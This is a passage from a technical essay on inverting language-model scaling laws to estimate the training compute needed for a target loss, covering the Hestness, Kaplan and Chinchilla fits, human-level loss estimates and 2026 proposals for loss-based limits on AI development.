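Two rows do not quite follow from the printed constants. For characters, an exponent of −0.092 gives growth of 836 times. Rounding the exponent to −0.09 gives the paper's figure of 971, which is 16% higher. For speech, the constants give growth of about 20 times, not the paper's 33.

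The word model needed 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters, and the character model needed 3.4 trillion characters and 146 billion parameters. On a single accelerator similar to Nvidia's V100, one pass through the data would have taken about 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. Hestness and colleagues also worked out how to train a redesigned word model on 2,048 accelerators, at just over seven days per pass.

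The word and character targets are equivalent. The word dataset takes up 3.9 gigabytes, or about 5.1 bytes per word, so the target of 2.48 nats (3.58 bits) per word is 0.70 bits per byte. But the 77 billion words projected for the word model are about 390 billion characters, roughly a ninth of what the character model needs. The word models of the day already had a lower loss, equivalent to 0.96 bits per byte against 1.30 for the character models, and each kind of model had its own curve. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the kind of model as well as the target loss.

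### How the projection turned out

Developers never scaled these recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, to such sizes, because transformers replaced them. Later transformers did reach losses near the target, though on other texts:

- Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reported 0.93 bits per byte for GPT-2 on enwik8, an extract from Wikipedia with its markup. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text.
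- Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020), in *The Pile*, measured GPT-3 at 0.72 bits per byte on their collection of web pages, books, papers and code. It had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or roughly 1.2 trillion characters.
- Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla to compress enwik9, a longer extract from Wikipedia, to 8.3% of its size. That is 0.66 bits per byte, from 70 billion parameters and roughly 5.6 trillion characters.

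The character projection of 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters is close to the last two. If each character counts as a token, the 6ND rule gives a training compute of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Chinchilla's. The projection was a good rough guide to scale, even though it was made when training such a model on one chip was expected to take millennia.

GPT-3 and Chinchilla did not confirm it, however, because the test texts differ in difficulty. The 2019 curves came from the Billion Word Benchmark, a set of news sentences in shuffled order. The text is harder to predict because a model can't use one sentence to predict the next. The Pile is easier because it contains code and other repetitive material. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it had probably seen much of enwik9 before.

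Estimates can also agree by accident. Assuming four characters per token, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that a model needs 144 billion parameters to reach 0.70 bits per character, almost exactly the 2019 figure, but the law with its published constants predicts 29 billion.

The 2019 formula also has no floor, and neither does the curve the essayist Gwern used to estimate the compute needed to halve GPT-3's loss. The missing floor is awkward because Hestness and colleagues chose language targets close to estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English, where their own sketch of a learning curve flattens out. If the entropy of their test text were 0.70 bits per character, no finite dataset would be enough to reach the target.

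### Human-level loss

People often treat 0.7 bits per character as the human level of text prediction. The figure goes back to experiments that Claude Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon showed a person part of a text, asked them to guess the next character until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. The possible characters were the 26 letters and the space.

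Let q_i be the share of letters that the person gets on attempt i. Shannon proved that the entropy per letter lies between two sums:

Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The proof assumes an ideal guesser, who always tries the most likely remaining letter first. With 100 letters of preceding text, the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

A value of 0.7 is therefore near the bottom of a wide range for the entropy of English, not a person's score at predicting text. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives each symbol, but Shannon's subjects only gave their guesses in order. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King got closer to a comparable human score by having people bet on the next letter, since the size of a bet indicates the probability a person assigns. They arrived at about 1.3 bits per letter.

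Shannon's method also needs a lot of data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated it online in 2019, with 172,954 guesses, and estimated the entropy at 1.22 bits per character. They found that small samples tend to give values that are too low. If the human level is 1.2 or 1.3 bits, the character models of 2019 had roughly reached it, at 1.30. A target of 0.70 is far below either human estimate.

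In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people on next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. In the first experiment, 60 people read the beginnings of web texts and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, less often than Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold.

The second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so participants saw two candidates, the real next token and one drawn from a small language model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Many such judgements, with a statistical correction for how the second candidate was drawn, give an estimate of perplexity. People again did worse than small models.

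These experiments may somewhat underestimate people's ability to predict tokens. The participants had little practice, tokens are unnatural units for readers, and the perplexity estimate relies on coarse judgements of probability. But people would have to do a good deal better to change the conclusion, because even a model as small as Ada outperformed them.

Human-level loss is therefore a poor target for a model meant to write or reason as well as a person. If Ada was the 350-million-parameter model in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, as its benchmark scores suggest, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 0.70 bits per character would take about 3,500 times as much compute under the refitted law, at four characters per token. Either figure could be described as the compute needed to reach "human level", yet Ada wrote far worse than people do. People write good text despite being bad at predicting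 tokens, so a target for writing needs another definition, such as producing text that a judge cannot tell from a person's.

### Loss as a limit on AI development

The proposals of late 2026 treat a loss as a limit that developers should not pass too early. In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's idea, labs could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each lab would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Eight days after Pachocki's article, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before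 each increase in capability.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects efficiency gains, which a limit on training compute would miss. Patel and Han found that, at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about a 44th of the compute. Their runs were small and they measured benchmark scores, so the figure may differ for frontier models and for loss.

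Kaplan's main objection is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score merged from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
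| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capabilities, but not an upper bound.

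Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the base models' tokenizer-independent loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a capability score as a linear function of loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the cap (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

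This is probably the best available number, but Ivanov doubts that it applies to the leading closed models. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that a cap would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Both would raise the share above what Ivanov measured in a period without a cap.

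Kaplan supports sharing loss data but, according to Faisal, would instead base limits on a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the labs to check the results.

### What inversion would tell a regulator

Inverting a scaling law is useful to a regulator while a developer is still planning a run, because there is no trained model yet whose loss the regulator could measure, even with access. Given a loss limit and a law fitted to the developer's current recipe, the regulator can estimate how much compute a well-planned model would need to reach the limit. The regulator could then ask for safeguards before a run of that size begins, or look for the chips it would need.

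The scaling law would have to come from runs scored on the same text as the limit. Each lab now uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared, as Faisal reports from Kaplan's article. A common limit would need a shared unit, such as bits per byte, and a shared test text that is kept out of everyone's training data and is long enough for a precise measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact.

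The published losses alone give little basis for estimating compute, because the estimate depends heavily on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that floor is closer to 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose that loss on this code fell with compute under an unchanged recipe and with the same exponent as in the refitted Chinchilla law. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the unnamed model's 0.76 would then take about 13 times the compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 1,100 times if it is 0.7.

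The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden fall in OpenAI's losses in early 2026 may have an ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. If it is right, inverting a scaling law fitted to the older models would attribute the whole gain to more compute, when part of it came from better methods.

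A compute figure derived from a loss limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved steadily at the rate Patel and Han's figures imply, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every 13 months. A regulator who turned a loss limit into a fixed compute threshold would have to refit the scaling law regularly, or models under the threshold would soon reach losses below the limit.

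Developers might also report a loss that makes a model look less capable than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but can be as capable as any other. A regulator with a trustworthy scaling law would at least have reason to investigate a large run whose reported loss was well above the prediction. But a developer who supplies both the scaling law and the loss could make the prediction match the reported loss.

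## How the shape of the fitted curve changes the answer

A scaling ladder covers a limited range of compute, and formulas of different shapes can fit its runs about equally well. They give similar compute estimates for a target loss within that range, but for a distant target the estimates can differ by a factor of thousands. One formula may even give a finite estimate where another implies that no amount of compute is enough.

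### With and without a floor

A pure power law, L = a/C^g, has no floor, so enough compute can reach any loss above zero. Its inverse is C = (a/L)^(1/g), so cutting the loss by a tenth multiplies the required compute by the same factor anywhere on the curve. If the curve has a floor, that factor grows as the loss falls.

Suppose a developer's models exactly follow the refitted Chinchilla law, which in terms of compute alone is L = 1.8172 + 2,709/C^0.1783, and the developer has runs only between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. A pure power law drawn through the losses at the two ends (2.554 and 2.141) has an exponent of 0.0382. Between those ends, it stays within 1.4% of the true curve, a gap that precise measurements would reveal but noise might hide. The table extends both curves.

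| Target loss | Compute without a floor (FLOP) | Compute with a floor (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| 1.8 | 9.4 × 10²³ | unreachable | |

### Gwern's estimate for halving GPT-3's loss

In 2020 the essayist Gwern used a pure power law to estimate how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would need to predict text as well as a person. The comparison used LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 3.0, or 1.92 with solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI had put human perplexity at 1 to 2, without giving a source. Gwern thought people were much closer to 1 and guessed that GPT-3 still had about twice a person's error.

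Gwern then assumed that the same ratio held for general web text, for which OpenAI had published a curve with GPT-3:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which puts its loss on the curve at 1.73. The target was half of that, so the equation to solve was

2.57 × (3,640x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

where x is the required multiple of GPT-3's compute.

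1. Dividing 2.57 by 0.86 gives 2.988.
2. Raising this to the power 1/0.048, or 20.8, gives 8.0 × 10⁹ petaflop/s-days.
3. Dividing by 3,640 gives x = 2.2 million.

The required compute rises so steeply as the target loss falls that rounding matters. Halving the loss exactly would take 1.9 million times GPT-3's compute, while Gwern's figure comes to 6.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would have reached that amount in about 2027, which Gwern already considered a little unlikely.

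A law with a floor can make a target such as 0.86 unreachable. The Chinchilla law's own floor can't be used to rule out 0.86, although it is far higher, because it belongs to different text and a different tokenizer. With its published constants, that law predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, not 1.73. A fairer test uses a curve for GPT-3's own text. If that curve has floor E and exponent g, the slope of ln L against ln C is −g(L − E)/L. With g = 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla law, a floor of 1.27 reproduces both GPT-3's loss of 1.73 and the slope of −0.048. The resulting curve matches Gwern's in loss and slope at GPT-3 but never reaches 0.86. Because the exponent is borrowed, 1.27 is not an estimate of the real floor. The example shows only that GPT-3's loss and the slope at that point could not settle whether the target was possible.

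Lukas Finnveden, who had made his own extrapolation of GPT-3's results, objected that the estimate took the gap to human performance from LAMBADA but the rate of improvement from general text, although the loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster. The estimate also had no source for human performance and left out an expected change in the scaling law at larger scales. He concluded that about 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to match crowd workers on the benchmarks closest to next-word prediction if progress on them continued as before. If progress slowed to the rate for general text, LAMBADA would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, so changing the slope alone raises the estimate by a factor of about a thousand.

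The estimate of human performance is an equally serious weakness. OpenAI put it at a perplexity between 1 and 2. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of 0.69 nats, which GPT-3 had already beaten with examples in its prompt (0.65). A perplexity of 1 is a loss of zero, which no power law reaches with any finite amount of compute.

### The contradiction in Kaplan's laws

The change that Finnveden had in mind comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 laws were all pure power laws:

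- L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 when only model size limits the loss
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 when only data limit it
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050 when only compute limits it, with C in petaflop/s-days

Inverting the third law gives C = 3.1 × 10⁸/L²⁰. Lowering the loss by 10% takes 8.2 times the compute, and halving it takes about a million times as much, whatever the starting loss.

Kaplan's team concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. The best model size grew as C^0.73, while the number of tokens grew only as C^0.26. The second law gives the lowest loss any model can reach with a given number of tokens. With tokens growing this slowly, that limit falls roughly as C^(−0.03), while the loss predicted by the third law, the compute law, falls faster, as C^(−0.050). The compute law therefore eventually predicts a loss below that limit.

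The compute law and the data law conflict at a target loss of 1.4 nats. The compute law predicts that reaching this loss takes 3.7 × 10⁵ petaflop/s-days, and a run of that size would use about 1.1 trillion tokens. But according to the data law, a model of any size would need at least 1.6 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. Recalculating the point from their rounded constants gives 1.1 × 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.49. Their other fits implied a compute exponent of 0.054 instead of 0.050. If we use 0.054 and keep the loss at one petaflop/s-day the same, the crossing moves to 2.2 × 10⁴ petaflop/s-days.

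They took the crossing to mean that their laws fail there or earlier. More speculatively, they suggested that a model at the crossing has extracted all the reliable information in the text, so that 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token. They thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, used more than a third of the compute at their central estimate of the crossing.

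The compute law can be used to estimate compute from a target loss only up to the point where it crosses another law fitted to the same family of models. Beyond that point, C = 3.1 × 10⁸/L²⁰ still gives an estimate, but it is inconsistent with the other law.

### Why Kaplan's data looked like a pure power law

Hoffmann's team found a floor on the loss, which Kaplan's team had not, and concluded that model size should grow more slowly with training compute C, as about C^0.50. Later work traced both differences largely to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and compute, and to the small size of their models.

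Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, applied Kaplan's method to artificial training curves that they generated from the Chinchilla law for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Like Kaplan's team, they left embedding parameters out of the counts, although embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters in total. They then fitted a power law to the best models. The best size appeared to grow with compute as C^0.78 with the refitted Chinchilla constants and C^0.74 with the published ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

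They repeated the exercise for loss against compute. In the refitted law, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). But a pure power law fitted to the artificial small-scale data had an exponent of −0.069, close to the −0.057 that Kaplan's team measured before adjusting for batch size. This power law fitted well even though the curves that produced the data had a floor of 1.82, so a good fit without a floor at small scale is not evidence that the loss has no floor.

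Porian, Wortsman and colleagues studied the same question using more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then changed one thing at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a set of web pages.

| Setup | Exponent for best model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.835 | about 3 trillion |
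| Operations in the last layer counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best training length for some of the small models. Getting past warmup meant training these models for too long, so data seemed to matter less as models grew.

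Hoffmann's team had suspected the learning rate schedule, but matching it to each run changed the exponent only slightly, and the final setup agreed with Chinchilla even with a constant learning rate. The two reconciliations agree that the schedule had little effect, and they agree on the effect of miscounting at small scale. Porian and colleagues give a more complete account because they start from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88 and also identify the warmup problem.

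Errors in training and in counting compute hid the curvature in their losses. The long warmup and poor tuning made small models worse than they needed to be, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count understated how much compute those models used. These errors nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence. With tuned optimizers and full compute counts, the losses curved, and a power law with a floor extrapolated well, though it did not for the untuned setups. The floor was still uncertain, since adding two more low-compute points to the fit moved it from 2.01 to 1.68.

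### Polynomial and exponential projections for images

The same problem arises with measures other than loss. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 papers to relate performance to computing power in five areas, including image classification on the ImageNet benchmark. Many of the papers gave no compute details. For those that did, the team compared two forms of curve. In the polynomial form, compute is a fixed power of performance, which makes the error rate a pure power law in compute. In the exponential form, compute grows by a fixed factor with each additional unit of performance.

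The polynomial form explained the data somewhat better, but the team considered the fits roughly equivalent and published projections from both.

| ImageNet error | Polynomial (gigaflops) | Exponential (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| 5% | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| 1% | 10²⁸ | 10¹²⁰ |

A gigaflop here is a billion operations, so the first row is 10²³ FLOP. Readers can reproduce the figures approximately by hand. In the polynomial column, compute grows as about the 14th power of 1/error. In the exponential column, compute grows by a factor of about 10^1.15 each time 1/error increases by 1. Reducing the error from 11.5% to 5% raises 1/error from 8.7 to 20, which multiplies compute by about 10¹³. Reducing it further to 1% raises 1/error to 100, which multiplies compute by more than another 10⁹⁰.

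Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to use this much compute. They concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets without much more efficient methods.

Google's CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, reached an error of 9.0% in 2022. Its pretraining took about five days on 2,048 TPU v4 chips, or roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁴ gigaflops at the chips' rated speed, which is two or three times the 2020 figure. For the same improvement, the polynomial form implies about 30 times as much compute and the exponential form about 600 times. Thompson's team had estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, which would explain most of the gap between CoCa's compute and the polynomial projection, but not the exponential one. However, one model is weak evidence, and its error was still well above the 5% target.

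### Curves that bend

Both the pure power law and the power law with a floor assume that the reducible part of the loss falls at a constant rate on logarithmic axes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped this assumption. In their formula, the slope can change at one or more points, called breaks:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i f_i)

Here y is the loss or another measure, x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data, and a is the floor. The product has one factor for each break. The constant d_i is the location of break i, c_i is the change in slope, and f_i sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor.

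They fitted this form and four simpler ones to small-scale results and compared the predictions for larger scales. The broken law was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks, but most of the language tasks were not plain language modelling. On the five tests that predicted a language model's loss from the size of its training set, the pure power law missed by 0.6% to 1.7%, the power law with a floor by 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken law by 0.04% to 0.10%. Adding the floor accounted for most of the improvement, and on one of the five tests the broken law did slightly worse than the power law with a floor.

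Far beyond a single break, the formula simplifies to a power law with the combined slope c₀ + c₁, and its inverse is

x = (b d₁^(c₁)/(y − a))^(1/(c₀ + c₁))

The slope after the last break determines the compute needed for a distant target. If the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla law fell as C^(−0.15) rather than C^(−0.178) beyond 10²³ FLOP, reaching a loss of 1.9 would take 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The formula can also describe curves that rise before falling again. Several scales may then give the target loss, and a model slightly larger than the smallest one that reaches the target could fail to reach it.

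A ladder of training runs that stops short of a break may contain no sign of it. When Caballero and colleagues trained a transformer to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720. A planner can use a broken law to describe a break inside the ladder, but cannot rely on it to predict one beyond the largest run.

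*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimizers using a simpler bent curve, L = a + b/C^c + e/C^f, with the same floor, a, for every optimizer. The curve can only get flatter as C grows, because the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. Solving for C requires a numerical method, but each target loss above the floor has only one solution. Using the same floor amounts to assuming that a better optimizer reduces the compute needed to reach a target loss but never makes an unreachable target reachable.

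Some sets of runs can be fitted without a floor. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of materials and found that a broken law without a floor described the effect of more data, while the effect of more parameters levelled off. When both varied together, the fitted floor was zero. The paper contrasts this with natural language, where it describes a floor as unavoidable.

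### Curves that couple model size and data

In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much data the model has seen. Kaplan's formula for N and D together did link the two:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

But *Practical Scaling Laws* points out that the two terms' exponents cannot be fitted independently, because both terms are inside one power. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss.

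*Skaling*, by researchers at Meta, restores the link between model size and data by raising the sum of the Chinchilla law's two terms to a power k. It keeps the separate exponents and the loss floor. If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. If k is below 1, increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. To test this, the researchers estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly from the 404 training runs in Farseer. The benefit of extra parameters grew with the amount of data, which no additive law can reproduce.

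They then fitted both laws to part of each dataset and predicted the rest. The table gives the average percentage errors.

| Held-out runs | Additive law | Skaling |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer, both | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Meta's own runs, larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Meta's own runs, more data | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Meta's own runs, both | 5.17 | 0.70 |
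| Hoffmann's runs, larger models | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Hoffmann's runs, more data | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The most striking result, 5.17% against 0.70%, comes from only three runs, and the corresponding advantage on Farseer is small. Still, Skaling was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. Extra flexibility alone does not explain this, because a nine-constant law designed for the Farseer data was less accurate than Skaling on all the held-out Farseer runs in the table.

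Errors of a few percent in the loss become very large errors in compute. The next table inverts both laws with the constants fitted to Meta's own runs. For the additive law these are A = 500, B = 710, α = 0.34, β = 0.31 and E = 1.75. For Skaling they are A = 5.3 × 10⁶, B = 7.1 × 10⁶, α = 0.73, β = 0.63, k = 0.31 and E = 1.14. (They are rounded averages over five fits, so the results are approximate.)

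| Target loss | Additive law (FLOP) | Skaling (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| 2.2 | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 13 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 21,000 |
| 1.7 | unreachable | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | |

The runs used for fitting went up to about 10²¹ FLOP, where the two laws nearly agree. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the additive law predicts a loss of 2.0, while Skaling predicts 1.8. Skaling better fits the three largest held-out runs, at about 10²² FLOP, but the data don't test the last two rows.

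Those rows depend mainly on the floor, which Skaling does not estimate reliably either. A low k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, and a high floor makes the total loss level off. Over a limited range of scales, these effects look alike. On Farseer, the fitted floor fell from 0.45 under the additive law to 0.03 under Skaling. The researchers do not conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. The data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible, because none of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off. Inverting the Skaling fit on Farseer would give a finite amount of compute for a loss of 0.1, but that estimate would not be credible.

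Even when the two laws predict about equally well, they can give different answers about whether a target loss is reachable. On Hoffmann's runs, k was 0.77, and the fitted floors were 1.91 for the additive law and 1.85 for Skaling. A target of 1.9 is therefore reachable only under Skaling.

The coupling matters less to a developer who always uses the same number of tokens per parameter. In another test on Farseer, the researchers held out the runs with the most compute at each ratio. Near the best ratios, a one-variable power law with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling and 3.47% for the additive law. Such a developer can invert the one-variable law, but won't learn whether another ratio would need less compute. That can be a large omission. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the additive fit to Farseer gives an optimum of about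 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling gives one between 20 and 40.

It is also unclear whether the coupling persists near the floor. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Its formula contains coupled terms and allows the loss to rise when a model overfits. Close enough to the best achievable loss, however, the formula reduces to a floor plus a separate power law for each input, as in the Chinchilla law. In Skaling, by contrast, k stays the same at every scale. If the coupling fades, a k fitted to small runs no longer applies at the lowest target losses, where the two columns above differ most.

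## How the fitted constants change the answer

Two teams fitted the Chinchilla law to runs from the same scaling ladder. For a target loss of 1.9, their constants give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 21. A target of 1.8 takes a finite amount of compute under one set of constants but is unreachable under the other. Much of the disagreement arose because the optimizer used in one of the fits stopped too early.

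### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu and colleagues worked from a chart in which Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted their runs as points, positioned by model size and training compute and coloured by loss. The replication team extracted the points from the chart's vector file and matched each colour against the 256 shades of the scale, which gives the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. The team excluded these outliers and fitted the law to the remaining 240, using the same penalty and grid of starting points as the original fit.

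| Constant | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The unrounded constants are not in the published text, but the team found them in comments in the paper's source file. The standard errors come from a bootstrap in which the team refitted the law 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from the original 240 with repeats allowed, and measured how much the constants varied. Individually, only E and β differ significantly from the published values.

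Rounding explains most of the poor fit. Changing β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by 13%, or 0.04 nats, for 100 billion tokens. This small change has a large effect because D, which is raised to the power β, is very large. The log-likelihood, the team's measure of fit, is 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refitted ones.

The other cause, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the optimizer, L-BFGS, stopped before it reached the best constants. L-BFGS stops when a step improves the penalty by less than a small threshold. The original fit averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it. A run whose loss the law mispredicts by 1% adds only about 10⁻⁵ to the Huber penalty, so the average was tiny from the start and its improvements soon fell below the threshold.

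The same fault made Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals implausibly narrow. In their bootstrap, too, the optimizer stopped almost where it started, so the constants hardly varied. They reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent relating the best model size to compute, but their own unrounded constants give 0.4565. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the narrower interval would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000 in total.

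The published constants also conflicted with the original paper's other methods. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the parabola method gave an optimum of 4.3 trillion tokens, or 25 per parameter, while the fitted law gave 12 trillion, or 69 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to curvature in their data and to the Huber penalty, which gave less weight to small runs. They then trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, fewer than their fitted law implied. The refitted law gives about 20, so the conflict came mostly from the bad fit. The new ratio is also uncertain, since for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

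Besiroglu and colleagues note in their summary that several later studies used the old constants. These include Sardana and colleagues' work on inference costs and Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

The error in the token ratio has little effect on the compute estimate, much less than the change in the loss floor. Under the refitted law, a developer with Chinchilla's compute who used 70 tokens per parameter would need about 17% more compute to match the loss that the optimal ratio would give.

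### Estimates before and after the correction

The table shows the training compute needed to reach each target loss, calculated by inverting the law with the unrounded published constants and with the refitted ones. The last two rows set the target relative to each law's irreducible loss.

| Target loss | Published constants (FLOP) | Refitted constants (FLOP) | Refitted relative to published |
|---|---|---|---|
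| 2.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| 1.8 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | unreachable | |
| Floor + 0.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 |
| Floor + 0.01 | 3.1 × 10³² | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 0.01 |

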